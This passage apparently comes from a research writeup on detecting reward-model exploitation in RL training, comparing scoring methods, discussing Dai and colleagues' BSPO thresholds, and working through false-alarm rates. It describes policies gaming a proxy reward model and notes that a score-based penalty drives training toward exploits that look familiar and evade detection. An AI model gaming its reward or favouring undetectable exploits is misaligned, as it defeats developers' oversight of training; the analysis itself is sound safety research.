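| Score | Late against early responses, same prompts | Overrated against other responses, same prompt and checkpoint | New against familiar prompts, same policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Exactly 0.5 | Exactly 0.5 | Probably high |
| Pooled | Above or below 0.5 | Unknown | Probably high |
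| Conditional | Above 0.5 if the drift is large enough | Unknown | Depends on how it handles unfamiliar prompts |

The middle column matters most for exploitation, and the theory predicts only one of its three entries. The test should include response length as a rival score, because a distance is useful here only if it finds errors better than a word count does. People should also rate a sample of responses, including some where the proxy and gold model agree, because the two may share errors. The whole experiment needs several random seeds, because Dai and colleagues' gap ranged from 9 to 18 points across three runs of the same setup.

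The last column would be a fair test of prompt scores. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no response to an unfamiliar prompt that the reward model can judge reliably. Their method can choose among tokens but can't reject the prompt, whereas a prompt score could be used to filter out such prompts before training starts.

### Harmless novelty and familiar exploitation

A response score can fail by flagging a harmless change or by missing an exploit that looks normal. Dai and colleagues' first run has examples close to both. The proxy reward model ranked 58% of the unsupported pairs correctly, so penalizing all unsupported responses also discourages many that it had judged correctly. It ranked 24% of the supported pairs incorrectly, and the flag missed these errors. Some were ordinary mistakes, including good responses that the proxy underrated, so the policy could have been exploiting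 at most 24% of the supported pairs.

A threshold that catches more harmful tokens also rejects more of the acceptable ones. BSPO worked well with thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001, but improved more slowly at 0.001 and at 0.0000001. Dai and colleagues suggest that the highest threshold rejected acceptable tokens and the lowest let harmful ones through.

False alarms matter more when exploitation is rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 responses exploit the reward model, and a score flags 80% of them and 5% of the rest. It flags 160 exploiting responses and 490 harmless ones, so about three quarters of the flags are false alarms. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged responses. If training automatically subtracts the score from the reward, the policy loses reward for 490 harmless responses, some of which may be improvements.

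Missed exploits become a bigger problem once the reward includes a penalty based on the score. The penalty lowers the reward for unusual exploits but not for familiar-looking ones, so the policy learns to use the familiar-looking ones more. The exploits that remain are therefore the ones the score is worst at detecting. A developer who measures a score's accuracy on an ordinary training run should measure it again on a run that includes the penalty, using a gold standard that played no part in training.
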